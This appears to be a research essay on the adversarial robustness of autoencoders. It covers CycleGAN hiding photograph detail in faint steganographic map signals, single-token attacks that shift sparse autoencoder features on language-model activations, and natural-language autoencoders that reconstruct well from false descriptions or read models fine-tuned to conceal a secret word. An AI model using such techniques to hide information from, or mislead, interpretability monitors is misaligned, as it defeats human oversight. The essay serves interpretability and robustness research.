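In CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of images, training itself can produce a very steep decoder. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. F and G train to fool two discriminators, the part of a GAN that judges whether an image is real. Training also minimizes the cycle-consistency loss,

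‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The first term makes F an encoder and G a decoder, with the map as the code.

Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the intermediate maps. In one photograph, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced perfectly, although the roof was plain grey on the map. When they amplified the map's contrast, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty. F had encoded the details of the photograph in this pattern, and G used it to restore them.

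This behaviour follows from the training loss. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. If F produced a clean map, G would lack the information to reconstruct the original photograph, and the cycle-consistency loss would be high. A visible record of the missing details would lower that loss, but the discriminator would then classify the map as fake. A signal too faint to affect the discriminator much keeps both parts of the loss low, as long as G amplifies it enough. If a detail has a contrast of 0.5 in the photograph and 0.01 in the map, G needs a gain of about 50 to restore it.

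The same inequality applies here as for the scanner. Two photographs of the same street plan have nearly identical maps, so a decoder that recovers both photographs must change its output a lot when the map changes slightly. Unlike the scanner, whose measurements are fixed by physics, F could learn a code that suited G.

Chu and colleagues added random noise to the map and measured the change in the reconstructed photograph. The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, had little effect, so most of the information was in the finest detail of the map.

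G responded in a more orderly way to changes that F had made. Chu and colleagues made two separate edits to a photograph, each adding a tree in a different place, and recorded how each edit changed the map F produced. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. When they added one of these changes to a different map, G did not always produce a tree.

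They also attacked G directly. Starting from an arbitrary map, they used gradient descent to find a nearby map y that minimized ‖G(y) − x*‖ for a chosen photograph x*. A change too faint to see was enough to make G produce almost any photograph from almost any map. They contrast this with the attacks on VAEs by Tabacof and colleagues and by Kos and colleagues, which needed noticeable changes to the input.

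Chu and colleagues relate this to adversarial examples by comparing the two objectives. The attack searches for a map that makes G return a chosen photograph, and the cycle-consistency loss trains F to produce such a map for every training photograph. In effect, F learns to generate adversarial examples for G. G becomes easier to attack because it trains on the same loss, and the change needed for a convincing attack shrank during training.

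A map with a hidden signal is off the manifold of real maps, because it differs slightly from all of them, but G received such maps throughout its training. The loss determined what G should do with them, so G learned its steep response, as a classifier learns to respond to non-robust features, rather than having it because of a lack of training data.

Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels, so that F could store the extra details there openly. G would then need to amplify its input less. Adding noise to the map between F and G during training might also help, because a signal weaker than the noise would be useless. However, F could learn to make the signal stronger. A VAE's sampling step already adds such noise, which may be one reason attacks on VAEs needed larger changes.

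## Autoencoders that read the activations of language models

An ordinary-looking map generated by CycleGAN could contain a hidden photograph, so the code did not mean what it appeared to mean. This problem is more serious for autoencoders that researchers build so that they can read the code.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Researchers train autoencoders on activations to find out what the activations represent.

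### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a code much longer than its input, but nearly all the values in the code are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. For an activation x, the code and the reconstruction are

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where training sets the weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and c, and the directions dᵢ. The loss is

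‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The second term pushes most coordinates of the code to zero. Each coordinate i is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The three autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

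In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they stayed at zero throughout a sample of ten million tokens. While a feature stays at zero, the loss gives its weights no gradient, but an unusual activation could in principle switch the feature on. Dead features therefore resemble the leftover weights of the flat-subspace classifier.

### Changing one token of the text

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker can change a sparse autoencoder's active features by replacing or adding a single token. They ran the attacks in four settings on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, using short texts, mostly of 5 to 30 tokens. After each text they added "The previous sentence is about" and read the activation at the end.

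| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole code | Make the active features as different as possible from the original ones | Make them resemble those of an unrelated text |
| Single feature | Switch on a very weak feature, or switch off a very strong one | Switch on or off a feature that differs between the two texts |

The study measured changes to the whole code by concept overlap, the share of the k most active features that two texts have in common. In the main test, on Gemma 2 9B, a one-token change could reduce a text's overlap with its original version to between 20% and 30%. The pairs of unrelated texts in the study were chosen to have an overlap below 30%, so the altered text had about as little in common with its original as with an unrelated text. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text.

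Attacks on individual features changed over 60% of the targeted features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. The attacks consistently failed to switch on the weakest features, which Li and colleagues attribute to those features being dead. If they are right, training left these features unconstrained, but changing one token was still not enough to switch them on.

Even a harmless edit, in which another language model replaced one word with a synonym, reduced the overlap with the original to between 66% and 73%, although none of the selected single features switched on or off.

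Overlap can exaggerate the damage because it ignores how strong each feature is. Suppose a code has 100 active features, all at right angles, and 30 of them are a tenth as strong as the rest. Replacing those 30 with equally weak ones lowers the overlap to 70% but changes the reconstruction by only about 9% of its length. Li and colleagues did find some larger changes, including one example in which three of the five strongest features were replaced.

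### Whether the language model changed too

The language model turns the altered text into an activation, which the autoencoder then encodes. If the encoder's output changes a lot when the activation has hardly moved, the encoder must be very sensitive to small changes in its input. But a large change in the activation may be enough to explain the change in output.

Li and colleagues checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property of the text from the activation, such as whether a request is harmful. The share of texts in which a probe missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the attacks. They concluded that the attacks did not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

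The probes do not show how far the activations moved, because a linear probe responds to a single direction and an activation can move any distance at right angles to that direction without affecting it. The study did not report this distance, so nobody can calculate the encoder's gain from its results. Li and colleagues also suggest that untargeted attacks work better in deeper layers because small changes to the text can cause disproportionate changes in the activations. If so, at least part of the instability comes from the language model.

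### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced an autoencoder whose code is a written description. Its encoder, the verbalizer, is a copy of the language model that receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The decoder, or reconstructor, is a shortened copy that turns the description back into an activation. With activations h rescaled to length 1, training minimizes the average of

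‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on descriptions that Claude writes after reading the original text, and later penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. Their autoencoders for Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

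They also looked for a hidden signal like CycleGAN's. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the exact wording carried little of the information. However, a paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so this test cannot show that the descriptions are accurate.

### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

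Another experiment in 2026 tested how much the starting descriptions matter for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally. For another, they told Claude to make every statement in the starting descriptions false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the finished autoencoders' statements about 1,000 new texts.

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained | Plausible statements at the start | Plausible statements at the end |
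|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Reconstruction error can be low even when the descriptions are wrong. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "recipe" in every description, and the reconstructor learns to swap them back. Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the error, but descriptions of texts about dogs now mention recipes. Multiplying every code by ten and adjusting the decoder to match also leaves the error unchanged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point philosophically, arguing that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing it.

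The real autoencoder may have worked from a few true details without learning such a consistent substitution. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, still explained 67% of the variance.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, proved that the smallest possible average error for a description z is

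2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that receive that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly narrows this to left or right is informative, but the mean of those two directions is zero, so the error is still 2, the same as with no description.

Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported statements and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues also tested the four open-model autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released, and judged 76% to 93% of assertions to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a separate language model could use the descriptions to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates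 at least 96% of the time, so unreliable descriptions can still carry a lot of information.

There is also evidence that some descriptions capture what an activation does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned this plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. Independent tests like this provide evidence about a description's meaning that reconstruction error cannot.

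In the experiment with false starting descriptions, the researchers compared two separately trained autoencoders on ordinary activations. Neither received a perturbed input, so this was not an adversarial attack. Reconstruction also succeeded. Training left the meaning of the code undetermined on the data itself, whereas the manifold argument concerns a model's response away from the data.

### What a small change would be

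An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but the smallest edit to text is one token. That is a fifth of a five-token headline, and replacing "safe" with "unsafe" reverses a sentence's meaning. Li and colleagues assume that the number of edited tokens tracks the change in meaning, but it often doesn't. Replacing a word with a synonym is a better example of a small change. An attacker who can only edit text is also limited to activations that the language model can produce.

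Activations can change by any amount, but their scale varies between models and layers, so a limit on perturbation size needs a reference length. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses the layer's median activation length. Its standard test steers a model toward a chosen concept by adding a vector of that length, which is a large change by this measure. The distance between the activations of unrelated texts would be another useful reference, as the distance between unrelated images was for image perturbations.

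The geometry of activations is less clear than that of images. Sparse autoencoders rest on the hypotheses that concepts correspond to directions and that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If so, each activation lies near a flat piece with one dimension for each concept active in it. The activations together then lie near a union of very many such manifolds, which could collectively extend in every direction.

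Activations fit these pieces only loosely. If a sparse autoencoder explains 65% of the variance, the typical distance between an activation and its reconstruction is √0.35, or 59%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. Sensor noise moves photographs off their manifold by much less. A better autoencoder might find a closer surface, but the manifold argument's first premise, that the data lie near a low-dimensional manifold, is not yet well established for language model activations.

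Measurements are also difficult because a few tokens have enormous activations along one direction. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard sparse autoencoders for three models used about 63 of their 64 active features on such tokens. A single direction this strong would also make the participation ratio misleadingly low.

Neither the study of sparse autoencoders nor the experiment with false descriptions was designed to test the manifold argument, and neither measured how the encoder responds to changes along the surface where activations lie and to changes away from it.

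### Autoencoders given altered activations

The closest thing to such a test uses spelling mistakes. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on stories without typos, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. When every word contained a typo, the number of different features active over a text rose by nearly 30%. They interpret this rise as activations leaving the learned manifold, often with a larger reconstruction error.

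This fits the first part of the manifold argument, but the increase was gradual, with no sign of a sudden failure after a small change. The typos were random, so they did not test the worst case. Suresh and colleagues also used the autoencoder to judge whether activations were off the manifold, but an encoder that is very sensitive to small changes could produce the same signs for activations that had barely moved.

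Pruning, which deletes some of a language model's weights to make it cheaper to run, alters activations without changing the text. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, proved that if pruning moves an activation by δ, the reconstruction error of an unchanged sparse autoencoder f grows by at most

(1 + L)‖δ‖,

where L is the autoencoder's Lipschitz constant. In their experiments, pruning methods that took account of typical activations, and so kept δ small, did less damage. The bound treats all directions of δ alike, so these results show that larger changes do more harm, but not that off-manifold changes are especially harmful.

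Natural language autoencoders can tolerate some large changes in the activations they read. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took autoencoders trained on the original models and applied them, without retraining, to versions of those models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They measured the squared distance each activation had moved, divided by the variance of the original model's activations. Two unrelated activations would score about 2 on this scale. The table gives results for prompts about the secret word.

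| Model | Median shift | Change in share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | −0.31 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the activations had moved about half the typical distance between unrelated activations, but reconstruction was only slightly worse. Reconstruction was much worse for Llama 3.3 70B and collapsed for a version of Qwen2.5 that had been further trained extensively on code. Distance alone does not explain these differences.

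Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizer sums and differences of activations. For analogies such as king − man + woman, computed from the activations of the words themselves, the description included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time. They then subtracted the original model's activation from that of each fine-tuned model. The difference lacks the component that all activations share, so it is probably unlike anything in the training data, but the descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models.

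An unfamiliar activation therefore does not always produce a meaningless description. But the researchers chose these changes for their meaning, and random noise also did little harm to VAEs that failed under attack. A direct test would be to look for the smallest change to an activation that makes the verbalizer produce a chosen false description. Comparing changes of equal length along directions where activations vary a lot and directions where they vary very little would show whether the weakness lies off the manifold.
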